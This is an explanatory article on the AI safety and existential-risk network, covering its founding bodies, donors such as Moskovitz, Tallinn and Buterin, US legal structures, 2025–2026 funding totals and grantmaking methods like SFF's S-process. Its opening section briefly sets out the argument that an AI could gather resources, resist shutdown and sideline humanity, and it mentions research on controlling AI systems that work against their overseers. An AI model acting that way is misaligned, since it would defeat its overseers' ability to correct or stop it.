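# AI safety organisations and existential-risk advocacy: funding, ties to AI companies and influence on policy

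## What the AI safety network is and how it began

The AI safety network is a loose group of donors, grantmakers, research groups and advocates whose main concern is that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Most of them fear an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They share funders, employers and often friends, but nobody directs them, and they disagree even about whether anyone should be building advanced AI. Three people founded the oldest of their organisations in 2000. The network now includes think tanks, lobbyists and political committees, and its money and ties to AI companies have become an issue in American politics.

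The argument behind it is roughly that companies may in time build a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. High intelligence does not guarantee good aims, since a very capable system could in principle pursue almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). Almost any goal also gives a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, because it can achieve little without resources or after being shut down (the instrumental convergence thesis). A superintelligence whose goals differed from ours might therefore push humanity aside without any malice, and we might be unable to stop it. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, concludes only that good behaviour is not assured and that dangerous behaviour is a common outcome unless designers prevent it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes much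 further and calls human extinction the default outcome. Critics dispute every step, including whether such systems are near, whether they would have goals in the relevant sense, and whether ordinary engineering would catch the faults in time.

### The founding organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky realised within three years that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute moved most of its research to alignment. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose declared on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly,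 self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This suggests that the institute was concerned with friendliness very early, and that it still planned to build such an AI throughout those years. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) brought the same worry into academia. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford University in 2005 with money from James Martin, who gave Oxford over £70 million that year, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI received only £1.3 million of this between 2006 and 2012, by Sandberg's figures. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and its first major project, which had European Union funding, was on the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI. AI became its main subject almost by accident. Bostrom started a book on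 existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI grew until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought the argument to the general public.

Between 2005 and 2016, Martin's school at Oxford supplied 60% of FHI's funding, the insurer Amlin 20% and private donors the rest. The sums Sandberg lists from these sources total a little over £4 million. In 2018 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy made a single grant of £13.3 million, about three times that total. FHI never spent a large part of it, because the philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who worked there and warns that his history is not unbiased, says faculty bureaucracy suffocated it. FHI's offshoots have outlived it, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, which left the university in 2021 to escape the same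 restrictions.

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which researches how much good particular charities do and at first had nothing to do with AI. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell. GiveWell's *Our Story* puts their starting capital at $300,000, all from former coworkers. In 2011, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, came to GiveWell for advice while they were launching their own foundation, Good Ventures. The meeting led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project that could look into any cause anywhere. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the project became Open Philanthropy in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had directed more than $4 billion across all its causes.

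GiveWell Labs began to consider superintelligence through a method for comparing malaria charities. It looked for problems that were important, neglected by other funders and tractable enough to allow progress. A danger that threatens everyone alive and receives almost no research funding does very well on the first two criteria, whatever one thinks about the third. The staff began exploring global catastrophic risks in 2013 and named AI a priority within that programme in March 2015.

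The arrangement also partly separated the donors from the choice of grants. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz worked with GiveWell instead of hiring their own foundation staff so that other donors could use the research too. But Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell, sits on Coefficient Giving's board, as GiveWell (2017) discloses.

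### Musk's gift

The last of the founding bodies, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), launched at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists five founders: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. In early January 2015 they brought AI researchers from universities and companies to a conference in Puerto Rico. The conference produced an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial", signed by research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and by the founders of DeepMind. Elon Musk attended the conference, and by 15 January CSER (2015), FHI's sister centre at Cambridge, had announced his $10 million gift for a research programme that FLI would run.

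The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited proposals and received nearly 300. Musk funded about $6 million of the awards in this first round. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Open Philanthropy's staff followed the selection, concluded that good proposals would be turned down for lack of money, and added $1,186,000. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* names 37 winning teams. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge policy centre, another award went to MIRI, and many went to university computer scientists new to the field. GiveWell called the awards the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

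The available figures are consistent with Musk having paid most of his $10 million pledge in instalments, but they cannot confirm the last $2 million. The terms spread the first $6 million evenly over three years. FLI awarded another $2 million in 2018, and *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) counts this round towards the original pledge, which brings the awards to $8 million. FLI's tax filings, reproduced in *Future Of Life Institute* by the news organisation ProPublica, show contributions of $10.4 million from all donors in 2015 to 2018 but do not break them down by donor. Money that reached researchers by some other route would not appear in these figures.

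GiveWell also disclosed close ties among the people involved. Daniel Dewey of FHI, who helped to run the competition, was a friend and former coworker of Nick Beckstead, a GiveWell analyst who took part in the funding decision. MIRI submitted two proposals. Its former executive director worked at GiveWell, and its current one, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped to assess the applications as an adviser. None of this shows that a weak proposal won, and such a small field could hardly have found reviewers who knew none of the applicants. But funders in the network were supporting people they knew, and disclosing it, from the beginning.

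### Effective altruists, rationalists and others

Many of those acquaintances had met through two movements. One, effective altruism (EA), tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces it to a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued that if you should ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, you should also make larger sacrifices to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. GiveWell supplied the research. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give at least a tenth of their income.

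Ord also worked at FHI, where the argument expanded to cover time as well as space. If distance in space makes no moral difference, perhaps distance in time makes none either, and people who may live in the far future count as much as people alive now. This view, called longtermism, makes extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because extinction also prevents all the lives that would have followed. Some effective altruists accepted this and moved to working on AI, while others kept working on global poverty or farm animals. The movement grew until 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, destroying the fortune and reputation of EA's most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried.

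The rationalist community grew out of a different interest, in how to weigh evidence, put probabilities on beliefs and notice one's own biases. Its early home was *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that FHI started in November 2006. Yudkowsky's essays from those years led to a separate forum, LessWrong. The two earliest organisations in AI safety therefore both helped create the community that supplied many of the field's later recruits. AFP describes heavy overlap between rationalists and effective altruists in membership and ideas. Both groups like to reason with numbers and take strange conclusions seriously, which helps explain the overlap. A person can still belong to one group and not the other, for example by giving a tenth of her income to malaria charities without ever reading LessWrong.

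People can work on AI safety without being effective altruists or longtermists. Longtermism is one reason to fear extinction, but wanting to stay alive is another. The 2015 grants went to people such as Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, who came to the subject from ordinary computer science. Others have since come from law, security policy or the AI companies. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis within the movement, but global health has received much more money for years.

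The number of effective altruists in AI safety depends on whether people are counted by what they call themselves or by their ties to the movement. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist, although the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement.

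### Kinds of organisation

The founding bodies did research, gave grants and held conferences. Other kinds of work came later, and with them other kinds of organisation.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Supplies the money | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Good Ventures |
| Grantmaker | Decides which projects receive donors' money | Coefficient Giving |
| Research group | Studies how to make AI systems safe | Redwood Research, which develops ways to control AI systems that may work against their overseers |
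| Third-party evaluator | Tests companies' models or investigates their incidents | METR, which measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own |
| Think tank | Produces policy research for officials | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Lobby group | Presses legislators to pass or reject bills | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sister body of a research charity |
| Protest group | Demonstrates in public | PauseAI, which wants a halt to the training of the most powerful models |
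| Political committee | Spends money on elections | Jobs and Democracy PAC, an ally of the nonprofit Public First Action |

Organisations can fit more than one of these categories. FLI both makes grants and campaigns. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. Donors also differ in how involved they are. Tallinn has given to FLI and sits on its board. Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency programmer who is by far its largest donor, has no part in its decisions, according to FLI.

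### What the law allows and what it reveals

In the United States, an organisation's legal form determines how much political activity it may pay for and how much the public can find out about it. Most research groups and think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, the charity may not support or oppose any candidate, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. A charity that wants a more definite limit can choose a sliding scale, which lets it spend a set share of its budget on lobbying, up to $1 million a year.

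Lobbying here means only attempts to influence specific legislation, either by approaching legislators or by urging the public to do so. It does not include balanced studies of a bill, advice to agencies writing regulations, or training people who later take government jobs. A charity can therefore have considerable influence on policy while reporting little or no lobbying. Private foundations, which are charities that usually hold a single family's fortune, face stricter rules, with a penalty tax on lobbying spending.

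Charities above a modest size must file a public return, Form 990, listing their income, spending and top salaries. The public copy omits donors' names unless the organisation is a private foundation. For example, FLI's 2021 return, as shown on ProPublica, lists $670.5 million in contributions without the donors' names. The public knows about Buterin's gift because it was widely reported and FLI names him as the donor.

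A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit for its purposes, and may back candidates as long as that is not its primary activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction, but it does not have to name them publicly unless they gave money to pay for particular election advertising. Advocates therefore often set up two organisations together, a charity for research and education and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying.

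Grantmakers don't have to be charities. Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company in 2017 so that it could fund more than 501(c)(3) organisations, according to Coefficient Giving. Such a company has no charitable tax status to lose by funding politics. It also files no Form 990, so outsiders depend largely on what it chooses to publish and on what its recipients report.

Super PACs exist to spend on elections. They may raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals, and spend without limit, as long as they give nothing to candidates and do not coordinate their spending with them. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. But when a donor is a 501(c)(4), the report normally names the nonprofit and not the people who financed it, so the public may be unable to tell whose money paid for an advertisement.

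## Who pays: donors, sums and concentration

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a married couple, supply most of the publicly traceable money for AI safety. Their grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, accounted for about 72% of what the field's main funders gave in 2025. Its share will probably be closer to half in 2026, because several other funders plan to give much more. People who own shares in AI companies may soon have more to give than all of these donors combined, though nobody knows how much of that money will go to AI safety.

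### Moskovitz and Tuna

Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and later co-founded the software company Asana. In 2010 he and Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, became the youngest people to sign the Giving Pledge, a public promise by the very rich to give away at least half their wealth. According to Observer, their foundation, Good Ventures, has about $10 billion in assets, and they have given away more than $5 billion so far.

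For years AI safety received a modest part of this. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, spent about $46 million on it in 2023. By 2025 Coefficient was directing over $1 billion a year to all its causes, over 50% more than the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). About $409 million of that went to AI safety and related dangers, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to the field's funders. This is almost nine times the 2023 figure, but part of the growth comes from a wider definition, because the 2025 figure includes a fund that also covers other catastrophes.

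Single grants have grown too. In July 2026 Coefficient committed up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. That is more than three times what Open Philanthropy spent on the whole field in 2023. Coefficient now also seeks other donors, and in 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from them. But the couple's fortune still supplies most of its budget, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

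### Tallinn and Buterin

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since it began in 2019. He supports restricting AI more strongly than most large donors do, and his stated priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. SFF's annual total was $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026.

The jump came from Moskovitz's money. Manifund reports that he joined Tallinn as a second funder of SFF's main 2026 round, in which Tallinn is providing $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29 million. Tallinn's own giving through SFF has therefore hardly changed since 2023, and SFF, which used to be the main alternative to Moskovitz's money, now gets almost half of its money from him.

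The cryptocurrency boom of 2021 brought in a different kind of donor. An anonymous donor gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Vitalik Buterin gave it $4 million. In the same year, Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) coins worth about $665 million on paper. He transferred them outright rather than pledging them, but the cash they would fetch could differ greatly from their paper value. Most were Shiba Inu, a joke currency whose creators had sent Buterin an enormous quantity unasked. Selling so many coins would push the price down, and a charity records a gift on its tax return at its value on arrival, regardless of what the coins later sell for.

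FLI therefore probably sold the coins for less than the sum on its 2021 return, but the gift still made it one of the few organisations in the field that can operate without funding from the large grantmakers. Even half the coins' paper value would cover about seven years of spending at FLI's 2025 level of $46.2 million.

### The rise and collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and was among the field's biggest funders for a few months. By one estimate from its grants database, it had committed about $32 million to AI safety by August, equal to 70% of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in all of 2023. The grants included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University.

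FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that it probably could not honour many of its commitments. Some grantees had already hired people or signed leases because of those commitments. Others had received their money and now had to consider whether they could keep it.

American bankruptcy law gave the Future Fund's grantees reason to worry. The managers of a bankrupt company's estate can reclaim gifts that the company made in the two years before it filed, if it was insolvent at the time or meant to defraud its creditors. The recipient's innocence is not a complete defence, because the money could otherwise have gone to creditors. The fund was only nine months old, so all its grants fell within the two years.

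Many recipients of grants paid after mid-August 2022 had to return them. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX that year. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

The 2025 figures show that AI safety relied heavily on Coefficient for funding. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Cameron Meyer Shorb, head of the Wild Animal Initiative, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That may be true of animal charities like his.

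### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

The fullest recent list of funders comes from Manifund, a platform where donors publicly fund AI safety projects. Manifund includes itself in the list. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026, with totals added.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna | $409M | $1B |
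| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pool of more than a dozen donors, active in Asia and Europe | Not given | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn's fund, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | $64M |
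| Lightcone Commons | New pooled fund; Tallinn and Moskovitz contribute | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | About $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small grants | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | Not given | About $10M |
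| Manifund | Public funding platform | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, for early-stage work | $1.2M | $4M |
| **Total** | | **About $566M** | **About $1.85B** |

The projected increase in the field's money, more than threefold in a year, is uncertain because the 2025 column consists mostly of grants already made, while the 2026 column mixes grants, plans and guesses. SFF has published its recommendations for 2026, so its figure is fairly reliable. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for everything it funds, including animal welfare. Manifund bases its $40 million figure for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund on private messages, but its own grants database, Trace, lists an estimate of $25 million.

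Manifund's $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is the least certain of the large ones. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that covers biological and computer security and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. It had not published a list of the grants by 1 November. Manifund assumes that more grants will follow and counts all of this work as AI safety.

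Coefficient's $1 billion has a similar problem of definition, since it covers all catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics. It is also well above the total of the grants that Coefficient has made public. The two funds that Manifund counts had listed $287 million in grants for 2026 by the start of November. The lists omit three awards that Coefficient has announced: the $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. With these, the total is about $527 million, a little over half of the expected $1 billion, with two months of the year left.

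Coefficient's overall budget also raises doubt about whether it will spend $1 billion on catastrophic risks in 2026. Smith says it is on track to give away $2 billion that year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says about half of that is a one-off grant to GiveWell. Spending the other half on catastrophic risks would leave nothing for farm animals or medical research, both of which Coefficient still funds. So either it will spend more than $2 billion, or some of the $1 billion will reach grantees in later years.

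Some money appears in the table twice. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years for its general costs, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August, put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons. Manifund expects such overlaps to make little difference to the totals, and the known cases are small.

### How concentrated the money is

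Coefficient's share is $409 million of $566 million in 2025, or 72%, and $1 billion of $1.85 billion in 2026, or 54%. Its share falls even though its own giving is set to more than double, because other funders expect their giving to grow even faster from a much lower base.

Coefficient's 2025 share changes little under different assumptions. Counting only its dedicated AI fund, and not the one that also covers other catastrophes, gives 67%. Manifund's table also omits FLI, whose grants page lists only $7.1 million for 2025, while its accounts show $26.7 million spent on grants, perhaps because they include payments on older awards. With both Coefficient funds counted, adding the larger FLI sum to the total lowers Coefficient's share to 69%. Including Coefficient's unpublished grants would raise the share, as would removing money counted twice. A range of two-thirds to three-quarters seems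 safe for private grants, though including government research money would lower it.

Coefficient's estimated 54% share for 2026 is much less certain. If a quarter of its $1 billion goes to pandemics and other dangers, its share falls to 47%. If it gives only the $527 million identified so far and everyone else meets their forecasts, its share falls to 38%. If the OpenAI Foundation's grants turn out not to be for AI safety, Coefficient's share rises to 62%. It is reasonable to say that Coefficient provides about half of the money in 2026, but the estimate is not accurate to the percentage point.

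These shares are for grantmakers, whose donors overlap. Moskovitz is also putting about $29 million into SFF and roughly $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Counting that money with Coefficient's would raise Coefficient's 2026 share by about two percentage points, but some of the money Coefficient directs comes from other people. If Coefficient turned down an organisation, it could apply to SFF or Lightcone, where different people would judge the application but some of the money would still be Moskovitz's.

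Such dependence is a danger even if the donors are honest and generous. Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, and Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that an organisation like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Redwood would have struggled to replace that money in 2025, when Longview was the only other funder in the table with a listed total above $36 million. Replacing it might be easier in 2026, since seven of the other funders expect to give more than $36 million.

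The couple's money is safer than Bankman-Fried's was in that much of it is already in a foundation, which must use it for charity, and it does not come from customers who may want it back. But Good Ventures' $10 billion would last only five years at $2 billion a year, without investment returns or further gifts from the couple. To keep growing for long, Coefficient will need other donors.

### New money from AI company shares

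Many of the most likely new donors work at AI companies. Founders and employees of a private company may own shares worth millions that they cannot easily sell or give away. Once the company lists on a stock market, the shares have a public price and many buyers, so the owners can sell or donate them more easily. Because Anthropic had early ties to effective altruism, grantmakers in the movement expect to receive some of this money.

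Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. OpenAI has not listed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has put the listing off until 2027, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that the company would probably be ready to list in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

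The most widely repeated forecast of new giving, about $40 billion a year, is based on a May 2026 blog post by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the leading AI companies would create about $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending a tenth of this each year would come to $37 billion, which Berger rounds up and compares to four or five Gates Foundations. The forecast assumes that both companies go public and that donors spend much faster than foundations usually do. Berger runs an organisation that hopes to advise these donors, so he has some interest in a large number. But in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion with the political theorist Rob Reich, he warned against taking it too literally, pointing out that the money depends on two volatile companies and that the real range is far wider than a single figure suggests.

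Forbes separately estimates roughly $300 billion in giving over the next several years, according to Fortune (2026). The two forecasts cover largely the same fortunes, so adding them together would double-count much of the money. Both include giving to all causes. For comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025.

Anthropic's own commitments are more concrete. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, goes through three sources of money:

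- The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. The board may add more if the company's value rises far enough. Anthropic has not said when the fund will start to pay out.
- Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, by an estimate from the news site TechCrunch. The company matches these pledges with up to three shares for each one given, which would add roughly $53 billion.
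- The seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the offer price. The company's listing documents describe these pledges as voluntary and revocable.

TechCrunch valued the first two at $156 billion in total, at a share price of about $95. By 23 November the price was $87.64, which made the same shares worth $144 billion. A day later the price had fallen below $83, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* in Dagens PS. Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of these commitments by about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026.

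Little of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Employees can also donate shares to donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

No one has reserved the money for AI safety. Anthropic's first gifts since it announced the fund went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and other charities in the San Francisco area, and did not come from the fund. Some employees will care more about global poverty or animal welfare, and KSL describes charities in both fields that hope for their gifts. But AI safety receives so little funding that even a small share would transform the field. If donors did give $40 billion a year and 5% went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion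 a year, more than its expected funding for 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation's paper fortune may be slow to turn into AI safety grants. Its assets were worth roughly $130 billion in January 2026, making it the largest nonprofit in the United States, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Manifund expects it to give $250 million for AI safety this year, about 0.2% of those assets.

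These sums are small beside what the companies spend on building AI. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Everything the funders in the table expect to give in 2026 would cover less than ten days of the payments due in those twelve months. Safety research would not have to match this spending to be adequate, because it mostly needs salaries, which cost far less than data centres. The table also leaves out the safety research that AI companies fund themselves.

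## How grantmakers decide who gets money

Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker, employs specialists who look for projects to fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks a dozen outside evaluators to put values on applications and uses software to turn those values into grants. Other programmes give one person a budget and let them decide alone, sometimes within a week. The choice of method matters most for unusual projects, which may have one keen supporter but are unlikely to win general agreement.

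### Staff who look for grantees

According to Manifund, Coefficient's staff usually find grantees through their own research rather than through applications. Of the 119 Coefficient staff who work on grants, 43 are on teams focused on AI. Coefficient's AI fund and its fund for wider catastrophes listed 232 grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. When grants are this large, it makes sense to spend weeks studying a single group. Specialists can also spot problems that nobody is working on and look for someone to start.

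Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, applies that idea on a large scale. Coefficient lists organisations it would like to exist and invites founders to start them. A founder can initially get between $200,000 and $2 million, and a successful organisation could later receive more than $200 million. This may fill gaps, but Coefficient's staff choose the problems as well as the people, which gives them great influence over what the field studies.

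Most of the other large funders work in a similar way. By Manifund's count, none of the five funders expected to give the most in 2026 takes general applications, and those five account for almost 90% of the money in its table. Groups unknown to these funders' staff therefore have few ways to seek money from them. Coefficient does run open calls for some kinds of work, such as events and mentoring, and aims to decide within three months. Macroscopic accepts proposals by email but does not answer most of them.

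### The S-process

SFF takes applications from anyone and judges them by a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve evaluators and one funder, Tallinn. It went roughly like this:

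1. For each group, an evaluator drew a curve of how much the next dollar would be worth as the group's funding grew.
2. The evaluators discussed the applications and revised their curves.
3. Tallinn drew similar curves for the evaluators, stating how much he valued letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. Software used both sets of curves to calculate a grant for each group.
5. Tallinn made final adjustments.

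The curves normally slope downwards because a group's first dollars do the most good. The first grant might pay for its only researcher and the tenth for a nicer office.

Here is an invented example, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. An evaluator called Ann values the next dollar to Group X at 10 − 0.02x, where x is the amount X already has. She values the next dollar to Group Y at 6 − 0.006y. The budget is 600. X gets the first 200, which brings its marginal value (the value of its next dollar) down from 10 to 6, the same as Y's. After that the software divides the money so that the two values fall together, until the budget runs out at the point where

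10 − 0.02x = 6 − 0.006(600 − x)

This gives about 292 to X and 308 to Y. Both marginal values are then about 4.15, so Ann would gain nothing by moving a dollar from one group to the other. Y gets slightly more even though Ann preferred X at first, because Y can use more money before the benefit drops.

A second evaluator, Ben, agrees with Ann about Y but thinks X is worthless. He values Group Z at 9 − 0.01z, while Ann considers it worthless. The funder trusts them equally, so each directs 300. Ben gives all of his to Z, because even the last dollar there is worth 6 to him, as much as the first dollar to Y. Ann divides hers between X and Y. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the software averaged their curves instead.

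| Group | Ann alone | Ann and Ben direct 300 each | Their curves averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 292 | 223 | 114 |
| Y | 308 | 77 | 357 |
| Z | 0 | 300 | 129 |

Averaging gives Y the largest grant because both evaluators think it is fairly good. When each evaluator directs a share, most of the money goes to X and Z, each of which one evaluator loves and the other would not fund at all. The grants also depend on how much the funder trusts each evaluator. If the funder let Ann direct 400 and Ben 200, Z's grant would drop to 200.

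The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* states that the process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone is excited about. SFF also includes a simulated evaluator whose curves are the average of all the others, which gives projects with broad but mild support a chance. In 2025 the simulated evaluator accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended.

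The 2025 grants include clear cases of both kinds. The three evaluators on the Freedom Track accounted for $1.56 million of the $1.61 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Freedom Track is one of two smaller panels that work alongside the six evaluators of the Main Track. Nate Soares of MIRI sat on the Main Track, so a conflict of interest may explain part of the gap. FAR AI, a safety research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated average.

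The curves look more precise than the judgments behind them. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been an SFF evaluator three times, writes that he worked well beyond the required hours and still could not investigate every promising application seriously. He relied heavily on rules of thumb. He also gave low priority to training programmes, partly because he expected other evaluators to favour them. If several evaluators leave the same kind of work to each other, it could get too little money even if they all think it worthwhile, but their discussions give them a chance to notice.

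### One person with a budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes about six to eight months to run an S-process round, from announcement to recommendations. For projects that cannot wait, it has about 40 "Speculators" with budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Each can approve a grant without the others' agreement, in as little as a week.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* uses an imaginary Speculator called Alice to explain how the fund holds Speculators to account. Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant, which leaves her with $150,000. The evaluators in the next round then judge the grant, and their curves put its value at $33,000, measured against the best dollar spent in that round. Tallinn decides how much money to put into refilling the Speculators' budgets, which in this example is three times the measured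 value of their grants. Alice gets $99,000 back and now has $249,000. If the evaluators had valued the grant at only $10,000, she would have got $30,000 back and ended with $180,000, less than she started with.

The grantee keeps its $50,000 either way. If the later round recommends $120,000, it receives the other $70,000.

Alice therefore gains influence by predicting what SFF's evaluators will like. This rewards her for sharing their tastes, and also for good judgment if the evaluators judge well. SFF says that Alice may also back projects the evaluators are unlikely to value, but her budget will probably shrink if she does. Speculators also influence the main round, because an applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of entering it. According to Manifund, more than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had one.

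Manifund's own "regrantors" also decide alone, but no panel later refills their budgets. Applicants post their proposals publicly, and a regrantor can fund one within days. In 2026, the platform had funded about 167 projects by 1 November, at an average of about $42,000 each.

Habryka announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026 as a faster variant of the S-process. Fifteen evaluators advise several funders through a similar system with less paperwork, and some invited people can make grants immediately, which the next round reimburses. The service charges up to 5% on top of the grants, including 2% for the evaluators. Lightcone wants to run a round every month, but the first has taken longer. Applications closed on 23 August and recommendations were due around 23 October. By 1 November Lightcone had published no list of grantees, although the forecasting site Manifold Markets had announced that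 it would receive $275,000.

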